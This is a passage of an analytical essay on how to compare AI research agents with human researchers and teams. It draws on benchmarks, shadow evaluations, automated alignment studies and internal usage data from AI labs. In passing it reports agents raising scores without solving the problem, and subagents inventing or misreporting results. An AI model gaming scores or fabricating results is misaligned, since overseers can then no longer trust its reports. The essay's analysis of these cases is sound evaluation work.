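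A longer horizon on METR's tasks may also show little about how well an agent would do an employee's tasks. METR itself lists several differences, which Witkin quotes. A program can score all of METR's tasks, so there is little room for disagreement about what a good result is. The agent doesn't have to coordinate with anyone. Few of the tasks limit its resources or carry severe penalties for a mistake. An engineer at a laboratory, by contrast, shares a cluster with other teams and can destroy a week of their work with one wrong command.

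Inside OpenAI, agents do much worse than the illustrative curve suggests. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), they succeed on 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The curve gives about 80% for a three-hour task and 70% for a six-hour one. The comparison is rough, since the models differ and OpenAI's staff choose what to give their agents. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that such gaps are to be expected, because researchers need tasks that can be graded mechanically as pass or fail, and these are tidier than real work.

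An agent's horizon also varies between parts of a job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) cites a finding by METR that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when an agent has to work by looking at a screen. If the horizon were 100 times shorter, an agent with a five-hour horizon for programming would have a three-minute horizon for clicking through a website.

### Experts and agents on the same research problem

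A time horizon depends on whether an agent completes each task. Much research work has no obvious point of completion, because a training script can always be faster and a model can always be a little better. For such work, it makes more sense to give experts and agents the same problem and compare how far they get.

RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems from 2024, was an early comparison of this kind. Most experts could make some progress on each problem in eight hours. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, agents of that generation did better than experts when both had little time, but worse when both had a lot. This is probably because an agent could read the code and produce a first solution while the expert was still getting familiar with the problem, but the expert learned more from failed attempts. Whether a laboratory concluded that agents were better than its engineers would therefore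 have depended on how much time it gave them.

Two other benchmarks tested whether agents could reproduce existing research. In PaperBench, agents had to replicate machine-learning papers. The best agent tested in early 2025 scored 27%, compared with 41% for people on the same subset of papers. CORE-Bench was easier because agents received a paper's code and data and only had to reproduce its results by rerunning the analysis. On its hardest tasks, no agent scored above 21% in 2024. A model from late 2025 scored 78%, and the maintainers then declared the benchmark solved. Gusev and Bernal Neira conclude from such cases that a failure is only evidence about one model on one date. They found no later results for RE-Bench or PaperBench, so the earlier results don't show that people still outperform agents on those tests.

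Anthropic gives each new model the same test. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and is asked to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude has to find a possible improvement, rewrite the code, time it and try again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

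Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how much the original code can be improved, so the result doesn't mean real training runs would become 52 times as fast. The comparison with a person working on the same code is still useful, but Anthropic doesn't say how much time or money Claude used, and a person with a week might get much further than 4x. The test does show that Claude far outperforms a researcher given one working day on a narrow task with a clear measure of success. Making code faster can take up much of a research engineer's week.

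Agents have achieved much less on code that people have already improved many times. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, the volunteers have reduced the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR compared the cost of further improvements made by people and by agents. To estimate the human cost, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each record. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. Contributors spent most of that time on ideas that failed.

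METR then let six models continue from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 for each run. It calculated an "expenditure horizon" for each model, which is the budget up to which an agent produces more improvement than a person would for the same money. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, enough to pay for 22 hours of human work at METR's rate. Closer checks showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random variation. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could be used in principle, though many were not very original.

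METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and newer models might do better. Still, METR's comparison is closer to what an employer needs than Anthropic's test, because it puts salaries, model fees and computing power into one budget. It also shows how an agent could be worth using for the first few thousand dollars of a project without being able to take the project over. How agents perform on an open-ended project over several days is a separate question, which needs a research team as the baseline.

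### Choosing the next step

None of these tests requires the agent to decide what is worth doing. Anthropic has tried to measure a small part of that ability. It reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate a problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that turned out to be a detour. It then showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

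Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. This is progress, but it doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic had chosen moments at which the researcher had done badly.

Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, which makes it less likely that the judge simply favours anything another Claude writes. The two results also give a rough idea of how the model might do in ordinary work. If a researcher chose badly at one moment in five and the same rates applied, the model would have the better idea about 29% of the time (0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 20%). The model would be better more than half the time only if the researcher chose badly at more than two thirds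 of such moments. Real sessions also contain many moments that are neither clear mistakes nor clearly good choices, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

A model with this record could still be a useful adviser, because a researcher who suspects she is stuck can benefit from a second opinion that is often better than her own bad idea. To replace her, the model would also have to leave her good ideas alone, but based on Anthropic's figures, it would usually swap them for something no better.

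METR's November update included tasks that depend more on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, which is work that METR's own researchers do. The staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and gets a score for each. This works well in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer immediately. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was right.

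### Equal on tasks, unequal in a job

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval comes closest to testing whether an AI agent can match experts on realistic tasks from across the economy. It covers 44 mostly digital occupations in nine sectors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed the tasks, many of which require a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. As Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* explains, other experts then compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and rate it as better, as good or worse.

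When OpenAI introduced the GDPval test in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching human experts, and GPT-5.2 later matched them. Yet Epoch AI observed in a February 2026 essay that the economic effects of AI were still muted. Slow adoption could explain part of that, but so could the design of the test. Each task comes with a brief, the necessary files and clear requirements, and the model only has to deliver once. In most jobs, somebody has to find out what the client wants, notice missing files, and change the work after a colleague objects.

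In one of the GDPval tasks that Hua and colleagues examine, the model acts as a federal grants manager and creates a tool for assessing how risky an applicant is. Graders compare the tool with one made by an expert. A good score shows that the model can make such a tool from a precise description. No one then uses the tool to review a grant, asks the model to defend it, or files the result for an auditor. OpenAI has also published only five GDPval tasks for each occupation, which is very little evidence about any one job.

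The same gap would exist at an AI laboratory. Suppose an agent writes experiment reports that experts rate as highly as a research engineer's. During the experiment, the engineer also noticed that one processor was producing errors, remembered that a similar fault had spoiled last month's run, and warned the team about to use the same machine. Comparing the reports would not show any of this work.

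Epoch AI's essay describes an attempt to hand over three pieces of the institute's work to AI, with the author spending 30 to 60 minutes on each. Claude Code built a working copy of an interactive website for an economic model, but many of the copy's predictions were badly wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from supplied data. After two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, the article still had so many small errors that the author would rather have started again. The last task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and newsletter, which takes a person about two hours. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser agent, copied the main text to the newsletter but invented the footnotes.

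These were informal trials by one person, and the models are now old, but newer models have not solved the problem. Later in 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on a trial of six models with real tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two that topped its index of AI capabilities.

An agent that succeeded at all of those tasks would still not be doing the whole job. Epoch AI's staff prepare for podcast interviews by writing questions in advance. If Claude wrote better questions, the hard part would become understanding the guest's answers and asking good follow-ups on the spot. The people who used to write questions would spend their time on that instead.

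The usual reply is that benchmarks can be useful without resembling a whole job. Hua and colleagues accept this, though they criticise how people interpret scores. Anyone can run a public benchmark on two models and see which does better. Studies of agents in real workplaces are expensive, often private and hard to compare with one another, and their results also depend on how well the organisation trains its staff and changes its routines.

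Benchmarks have recorded rapid progress. On Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks from real scientific work, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10%, GPT-5.6 Sol 22%, Claude Fable 5.1 53% and GPT-6 Astra 65%, though the last two figures come from the developers. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on the company's second version of GDPval, which has longer assignments. Results from actual work have also improved. The 46% and 35% success rates on OpenAI's own research tasks were 23% and 13% in March.

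Scores can therefore show that one model is better than another, even if they make both look closer to matching an employee than they are. A laboratory can use them to choose which model to try on its 60 sampled tasks, and to decide when a new model is different enough to justify running the comparison again.

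## Comparing groups of agents with a small research team

A group of agents could match each member of a research team on sampled tasks and still be unable to do the team's work, because the team also has to divide a loosely defined question into separate jobs, share what its members learn, drop approaches that aren't working and agree on what to report.

A test of one agent on one task involves very little of the coordination that goes on in a research team. Suppose the team of five described earlier has a month to find out why a model got worse at arithmetic after it was trained on a new language. The research lead asks the data specialist to check the training data and the researcher to reproduce the fault in a smaller model. On the second day, the data specialist discovers that a tenth of the arithmetic examples went missing when someone converted a file. If she tells the researcher,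 he cancels his experiments and starts better ones. If she only writes it in a log that nobody reads, he may spend two weeks on a theory about how languages interfere with each other. Later they disagree about whether the missing examples explain the whole problem, and the lead has to decide whether settling the question justifies another week of computing.

### How the design can favour one side

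An organiser who wants to compare agents with such a team has to make several choices, and each can tilt the result.

| Choice | Favours agents | Favours people |
|---|---|---|
| Team size | Five people face hundreds of agents | Five people face five agents, which cost far less |
| Time | A few days, most of which people need for reading | Several months, in which agents may lose track of their instructions |
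| Computing budget | Large enough to try everything | So small that each experiment needs careful choice |
| Who sets the question | An organiser who also supplies a precise goal | The human team, which picks a topic it knows |
| Who grades | A program that scores every attempt | Experts who have already answered the question in their own way |
| Help allowed | Staff give agents hints that nobody counts | People can ask colleagues but agents can't |

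As in the comparison with one employee, it is fairer to give the agents and the human team the same budget than to match the number of agents to the number of people. The organiser can spend the agents' budget on many agents working in parallel or on one agent that does more computation on each step. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) analyses this trade-off mathematically. Testing both options would show whether a group of agents does better than a single agent with the same budget.

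### Two papers that their shadows could not match

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, introduced a method they call shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to grade the agent's work as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

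Earlier tests of open-ended research often sent AI-written papers to ordinary conference reviewers, whose judgments are unreliable. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only those that are accepted.

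Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The other was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. That paper required a detector that would signal when TabPFN became less accurate on new data, before anyone knew the right answers.

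Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 for model fees, separate credit for processors, its own virtual computer and access to the web. It could start other agents, called subagents, and delegate work to them. A reviewing subagent and three outside AI tools could comment on its drafts. The organisers intervened three times, to fix a bug in the agent software, to extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for a rewrite because the papers were so hard to read.

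The agents did all the engineering. They also reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The literature reviews impressed the original authors, who thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

But both authors rejected the results. On a scale from 1 to 6, where 4 is a borderline acceptance, the personality paper got a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1. The reviewers criticised the choice of data and experiments, the conclusions and the writing. The agents did produce a few interesting minor findings. For example, training a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not make it behave badly more generally.

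Kirgis and colleagues attribute the result to five failures:

- The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. They tested their hypotheses on small, handpicked or artificial datasets and treated the outcome as conclusive.
- They responded to criticism without creativity. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly added caveats and made narrower claims.
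- They did not return to the start when an approach failed. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and never changed direction again. It concluded that no detector of the required kind could exist, which its reviewer called a "proof by example".
- They managed time and money badly. The agent working on personality traits had planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.
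- They lost track of instructions. Both papers exceeded the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review.

A repeat of the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's agent software, had similar problems. The model made one clear improvement by finding a real dataset whose data had changed over time or between places. However, it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on small trials, and had little left to test its best idea properly.

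Two cases are too few to establish how often agents fail. An agent that answers half of such questions would still fail on both a quarter of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, two failures rule out only success rates above about 78%. The logs are more informative than the number of failures, because the same mistakes appeared in different projects and with different models.

The AI's papers were also judged by the standard of a conference, NeurIPS, rather than against the work of people who had six days. NeurIPS rejects most of what human researchers submit, and the original authors had spent months on their papers and used far more computing power. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that several of them were already known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near. They published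 the reviews, and the detailed logs for the personality paper, so that others could check their interpretation. Newer models might do better if the test were repeated.

### Nine agents against two researchers

Anthropic's researchers got a very different result a few months earlier, in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents a problem from alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. The researchers used a weak model to train a stronger one, with the weak model standing in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model labels the training examples, often wrongly, and the agents have to find a way for the strong model to learn the task well anyway.

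They measured success by the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

PGR = (S − W)/(C − W)

W is the weak model's score, C is the strong model's score after training on correct labels, and S is the strong model's score after training with only the weak model's help. If W were 60% and C were 80%, a PGR of 0.23 would mean that S was 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 would mean that S was 79.4%.

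Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. They ran for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour including computing. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day at $150 an hour, their time cost $16,800. By that estimate, the agents scored higher on a similar budget, though they worked about seven times as many hours.

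Each agent worked separately, but they shared findings on a forum and could download one another's code. People gave each agent a different broad starting direction. Agents in a group without assigned directions were soon all trying the same few approaches, and the group improved more slowly and ended with a lower score. But Wen and colleagues found that imposing a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing made the agents perform worse, because they could no longer run a quick trial before committing to a full experiment.

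The human baseline was fairly weak because the two researchers tuned methods that others had invented, while the agents could invent their own. The agents could also submit unlimited answers for scoring, and some found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' ideas on new kinds of data. One worked for both mathematics and programming, and the other worked only for mathematics. They also tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, and it improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance.

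### Thirty human ideas

A larger study followed in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception and flattery. For each kind, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on a single processor, and posted the scores on a shared leaderboard. A method's score depended on how far it closed the gap to perfect behaviour on three to five benchmarks. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

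For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers submitted 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten behaviours. Each researcher had up to eight hours, and the organisers then implemented the ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven behaviours, after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues say that this isn't a direct comparison, because the human researchers never saw their results and could not improve their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which scored well by luck. If all methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of two points, the best of 150 would score about five points too high on average, while the best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per behaviour, would score about two points too high. Luck does not explain the whole result, since the agents' leading methods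 also improved behaviour on benchmarks the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether people could help by choosing the starting idea. Agents began with a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own in 30 others, and the two sets of runs reached similar scores. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either, whereas assigned directions had clearly helped in the April study. The newer model may have needed less guidance, or the literature survey given to all the August agents may already have provided enough ideas.

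In a more realistic case, the August study also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% on an automated test of behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. So agents can sometimes improve large models as well as small ones, at least when an automated test can measure the improvement.

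### Why the results differ

| | Shadow evaluations | April study | August study, main experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | One Opus 4.8 agent with subagents | Nine Opus 4.6 agents | Five Opus 4.8 agents per behaviour |
| Time | Six days | Five days | Up to 48 hours |
| Measure of success | Grade from the original authors | Share of a gap recovered | Share of a gap closed on several benchmarks |
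| Human comparison | Standard of a leading conference | Two people tuning existing methods | 30 ideas, with no chance to revise them |
| Result | Both papers rejected | 97% against 23% | Agents ahead on all seven behaviours |

An obvious explanation is that Anthropic's agents had a fixed question and an automatic score. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Experts agree on whether an answer to a crisp task is right, as with writing code for an experiment, but may reasonably disagree about a fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply. The shadow evaluations fit this explanation, since within a single project the agents completed the engineering but chose the wrong experiments.

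The nine agents behind Anthropic's better result in April ran on an older model than the two that failed, so a stronger model can't explain the difference. A bigger budget probably can't either, because the shadow agents left much of theirs unspent.

However, the question was fixed in all three studies. The TabPFN brief was especially detailed and specified something measurable, a detector that gives an alarm when accuracy falls, and the agent calculated scores for its detectors. But the agent had to choose the data and decide which results would be convincing, and it mostly chose data it had altered itself. In the weak-to-strong study, people had already chosen the datasets, built the test and removed many misleading patterns, so the agents didn't have to make the kind of decision that ruined the TabPFN paper.

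Agents need more than frequent feedback. The shadow agents received many reviews that identified the same faults that the human experts found, but the reviews listed serious and minor problems together, so an agent could fix ten small complaints and still have a bad paper. An agent with a numerical score could see within hours whether a new method was better than the last.

Some of the contrast must also come from the different human standards, since it is easier to beat two people who tune old methods for a week than to produce a paper that experts would accept. Someone could separate the two explanations by turning the TabPFN question into a scored contest with fixed datasets, and by asking the weak-to-strong agents to design their own test and write a paper. If the automatic score is the main cause, the agents working on the TabPFN question should do better than before and the weak-to-strong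 agents should do worse.

### Starting from a human project

Research teams make many decisions that a final grade does not show. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (Si, Chu and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether agents make the same decisions as people. It split each of 152 papers chosen for talks at ICLR 2026, another leading machine-learning conference, into three tasks, giving 456 research trajectories. The agent had to develop an idea from the paper's references and a general direction, plan experiments for the paper's actual idea, and write a paper from its actual findings. Each task began with the human version of the previous stage, so an early mistake could not affect later tasks.

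A language model scored each result against a checklist drawn from the human paper, giving one point for each element the agent had included, half a point for a partial match and nothing for a miss. The average scores were 0.29 for the best idea per paper, 0.36 for experiment plans and 0.65 for written papers. The best ideas matched the human paper's research problem on 42% of the relevant items, but its method on only 12%. About 78% of the ideas mainly combined elements of the papers the agents had been given.

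These scores measure similarity, not quality, so an agent that had a better idea than the original authors would score badly. Two human teams with the same references would probably choose different projects too, so we can't tell how low 0.29 is without scoring human teams the same way. The scores may rise from stage to stage simply because there are fewer ways to write up known findings than to choose a new project. Si and colleagues mainly used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, because it had finished training before the papers appeared.

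A laboratory could learn more by having agents continue logged human projects. Suppose it has kept all the code, messages and results from a six-month project. It could restore the project as it stood after two months, have a group of agents continue it for a month, and compare their progress with the human team's over the same month. It could repeat this from other starting points. If the agents do well starting from the fourth month but badly starting from the first, they can probably carry out a plan but not come up with one. Anthropic's test with replayed research sessions was a more limited version of this, in which models only suggested the next step and nobody carried it out.

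The method has its own biases. Logs leave out conversations in the corridor, so the agents would know less than the team did. But if the laboratory keeps good logs mostly of successful projects, the agents would start from directions that people had already chosen well. The human team's result also depends partly on chance. The team may have found the answer by luck, or lost a week to a broken cluster.

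### Whether a group beats its best member

A group of agents doesn't always use its best member's ideas. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, had groups of four language models discuss a problem for four rounds and then vote. On difficult benchmarks, the groups fell short of their best member's score by 6.3% to 41.1% of that score. They fell short even when the researchers told them which member was the expert. The models tended to compromise between the expert's answer and the others, and larger groups compromised more.

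Older studies cited by Pappu and colleagues found that human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is. The agents' tendency to compromise did have the advantage of limiting the effect of a member that tried to sabotage the group. No agent in the experiment had authority over the others, but a laboratory could appoint one as research lead, much as the shadow evaluations had a main agent that checked its subagents. In those projects, subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case.

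Copies of one model share blind spots, which also limit how much a group can gain over a single agent. If each of N agents had an independent chance p of solving a problem, at least one would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested 13 small models on school mathematics. A single agent solved 34.3% of the problems on average. For 30 agents, the formula gives almost 100%, but in the experiment at least one of the 30 was right on only 54.4% of the problems.

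They also use a formula for how many independent agents a group is really worth:

N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors. If ρ is 0.5, 30 agents are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and adding more copies cannot raise this above 2. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same problem in research, because agents that share weights and training data may agree on a wrong conclusion.

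Finding the right answer is also useless if the group doesn't recognise it. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that voting gained almost nothing over a single agent. Letting agents see other answers and revise their own helped a lot, but seeing one other agent's answer helped as much as seeing 29. The models were small and had to answer before explaining their reasoning, so some of the gain probably came from a second chance to think.

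Groups do better when sharing is useful and somebody can check the result. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from one of their runs, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though they tried this only once. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe much larger groups in mathematics. OpenAI used about ten thousand agents for 88 hours to produce a proof about the equations of fluid flow. A computer program then checked the proof, although mathematicians had not finished their own review by late September 2026. With such a checker, an agent that finds a correct proof doesn't have to persuade the others.

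Groups of agents have beaten human teams in a direct comparison on creative tasks. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) compares ideas from 114 human teams with ideas from groups of three or six agents. The human teams' ideas had an average creativity score of 0.151. Single agents based on GPT-4.1 scored 0.253, and the best arrangement of several such agents scored 0.298. About two thirds of the advantage over people therefore came from the model, and the rest came from combining agents. Neither the people nor the agents had to make their ideas work, which is the step the shadow agents struggled with.

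The general evidence is similarly mixed. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and concludes that the benefit of a group depends heavily on the task. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) puts the burden of proof on those who want to use several agents to serve users. Anthropic summarises a study in which teams of agents found more effective solutions than single agents but were less aligned with what people intended. A laboratory should therefore check how a group got its result as well as how good the result is.

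Simulated companies could test more of this everyday coordination. In TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in an imitation software firm, an agent uses internal websites and gets information from colleagues played by language models. Fortuna and Bertalanič classify it as a task where the weakest contribution determines the result, at least if the work passes through a strict series of steps. A good score would be stronger evidence that an agent can work with colleagues than that agents could run the firm, since the benchmark's designers decide what work needs doing.

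### A protocol for five people and one month

A laboratory that wanted to know whether agents could replace a team of five could run the following comparison:

1. It selects six questions from finished but unpublished projects. Three come with fixed data and an automatic score. For the other three, the team has to choose its own data and decide what would count as an answer. Someone who will not take part writes the instructions.
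2. Three contestants work on each question: five people who are new to it, a group of agents, and a single agent with the group's whole budget. The people fill the five roles described earlier and may use their normal AI tools, because that is the team the laboratory would be giving up.
3. Five people working 160 hours each at $150 an hour cost $120,000, so the agents get $120,000 for model fees. All contestants get the same additional computing budget, and the people's AI fees come out of theirs. At $22 an hour, the agents' money would keep seven agents running day and night for a 30-day month.
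4. Staff may repair broken equipment for anyone. An outside research lead meets each contestant for one hour a week. The laboratory records all other help and charges for it at $150 an hour.
5. On the tenth day, the organiser gives every contestant a new result that makes one of the obvious approaches to its question much less promising. The laboratory records how long each contestant takes to respond and whether it changes its plan.
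6. An editor puts the final reports into the same format. The original researchers and two other experts grade them without knowing who wrote them, and engineers test the methods on data that no contestant has seen.
7. Another team spends a week trying to build on each result. This should expose code that only its author can use and conclusions that fail in the next experiment.

The laboratory should decide what would count as a win before the comparison starts. If people and agents were equally good and there were no ties, the agents would win all six questions by chance about 1.6% of the time, and at least five about 11% of the time. Five wins would therefore be much less convincing than six.

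The 18 contestants would cost $2.16 million, not counting the additional computing, the grading and the final week. That is expensive for a test, but it is only about 1% of the $200 million a year that the invented laboratory pays the 400 people its director wants to replace. Comparing the results on the two kinds of question would also be useful. If the agents won the three scored questions but lost the three open ones, the laboratory could give agents more of its scored projects but would still need people who can turn an open question into one with a score.

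## Measuring output inside a working organisation

A laboratory that already uses agents can learn about them from its own records, without staging a contest. The records can show how long the agents run, how much code staff add to shared projects, how many experiments they start and how often agents finish the tasks they are given. OpenAI and Anthropic both published such figures in 2026. Most of these figures are easy to collect, but the easiest ones measure activity, and an organisation can become much more active without producing much more research.

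### How long the agents run

OpenAI counts agent-workdays, each of which is eight hours of running time by one agent, whatever the agent achieves. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, its agents had run for fewer hours in total than its people worked.

In the team of five, the same ratio would mean about 15 agents running throughout the working day. This would not be equivalent to gaining 15 colleagues, because an agent that repeats the same mistake for eight hours counts as much as one that finishes an experiment. If a new model did the same work in half the time, the ratio would fall even though the team would be better off.

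OpenAI also reports that its median researcher used more than $600 of model time a day, at the prices it charges customers, and that a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. An engineer paid $150 an hour costs $1,200 for an eight-hour day, so the heaviest users' model time is priced at several times their own pay. This is weaker evidence that the agents are worth the price than it would be if the researchers paid for the model time themselves. OpenAI pays for it, and presumably runs its models for less than it charges customers, so a $7,000 day may include a lot of work that nobody would have bought at that price.

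AI use can grow much faster than anything the organisation produces. *How agents are transforming work* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that median use in OpenAI's research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, measured in output tokens (the pieces of text or code that a model writes). It rose 32-fold in customer support and 27-fold in engineering. OpenAI expects research progress to grow more slowly than measures like these.

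It is more useful to know what the agents do. OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens by Epoch AI's list of research tasks and found that most of the tokens in January went to research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. That fits OpenAI's account that people choose the research, but it is weak evidence because planning takes few words. For example, an agent might write 50,000 tokens of code to test an idea and 20 to recommend dropping it.

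In OpenAI's usage data, the best sign that agents do work people used to do comes from its help desks. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had failed. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-staffed channel where questions rose to make up for the drop. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours this saved.

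### Code and experiments

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This share doesn't measure output, because it could reach 100% without the company producing more software.

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

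Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out how large the real gain might be, though some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. He starts from a standard economic formula in which a researcher's output Y depends on the amount of code C and the amount of everything else N, such as reading, planning and writing:

Y = C^β × N^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of working time that the researcher spent on code before AI. If C grows by a factor of M and N stays the same, output grows by a factor of M^β. For a researcher who used to spend half her time coding, eight times as much code means 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much output. The result depends heavily on β, rising from 1.9 times if she spent 30% of her time on code to 4.3 times if she spent 70%.

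It depends much less on how easily extra code can stand in for other work, which economists express as the elasticity of substitution. Kwa's calculations for a researcher who used to spend half her time on code show why:

| Elasticity of substitution | Code per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (code is a poor substitute for other work) | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
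| 1 (the formula above) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 3 (code is a good substitute) | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

In the first row, AI has made coding so fast that the researcher spends most of her week on other things and still produces eight times as much code. In the last row, AI speeds up coding less, but she spends almost all her time on it. Anthropic could find out which row is closest to reality by measuring how its researchers spend their time.

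The larger uncertainty is whether a line of code is as valuable as it used to be. AI may write more lines to do the same thing. In a 2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing, a middle estimate that Kwa calls sketchy, then eight times as many lines amounts to only 4.4 times as much code by the old standard, and output roughly doubles. People also ask AI for programs they would never have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include building a web page for watching long agent runs and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check. After such corrections, his central estimate is that coding agents make an Anthropic researcher about 2.5 times as productive.

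OpenAI similarly tracks the number of experiments per active experimenter, which reached a record in August 2026, in data that begin in January 2025. OpenAI notes that the rise coincided with greater use of its coding agent, Codex, but also with a large increase in its researchers' computing power. They might have run many of the extra experiments without agents. Agents also make it easy to start an experiment before anyone has considered whether the result would matter, so an organisation could run more experiments and learn less from each one.

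### Whether the agents succeed

A record of completed tasks is a closer measure of useful output than a count of lines of code. OpenAI has an AI system read its researchers' sessions with agents and judge whether each task succeeded. The 46% and 35% success rates on two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks come from these judgments and exclude sessions whose outcome the system couldn't determine. If those sessions were mostly failures that nobody recorded, the true rates are lower.

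Over six months, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If the same was true of the most recent successes, agents completed fewer than 18% of recent tasks of that length without help. OpenAI counts a one-word approval and an hour of debugging alike as interventions, but the difference matters a great deal for whether agents could replace staff.

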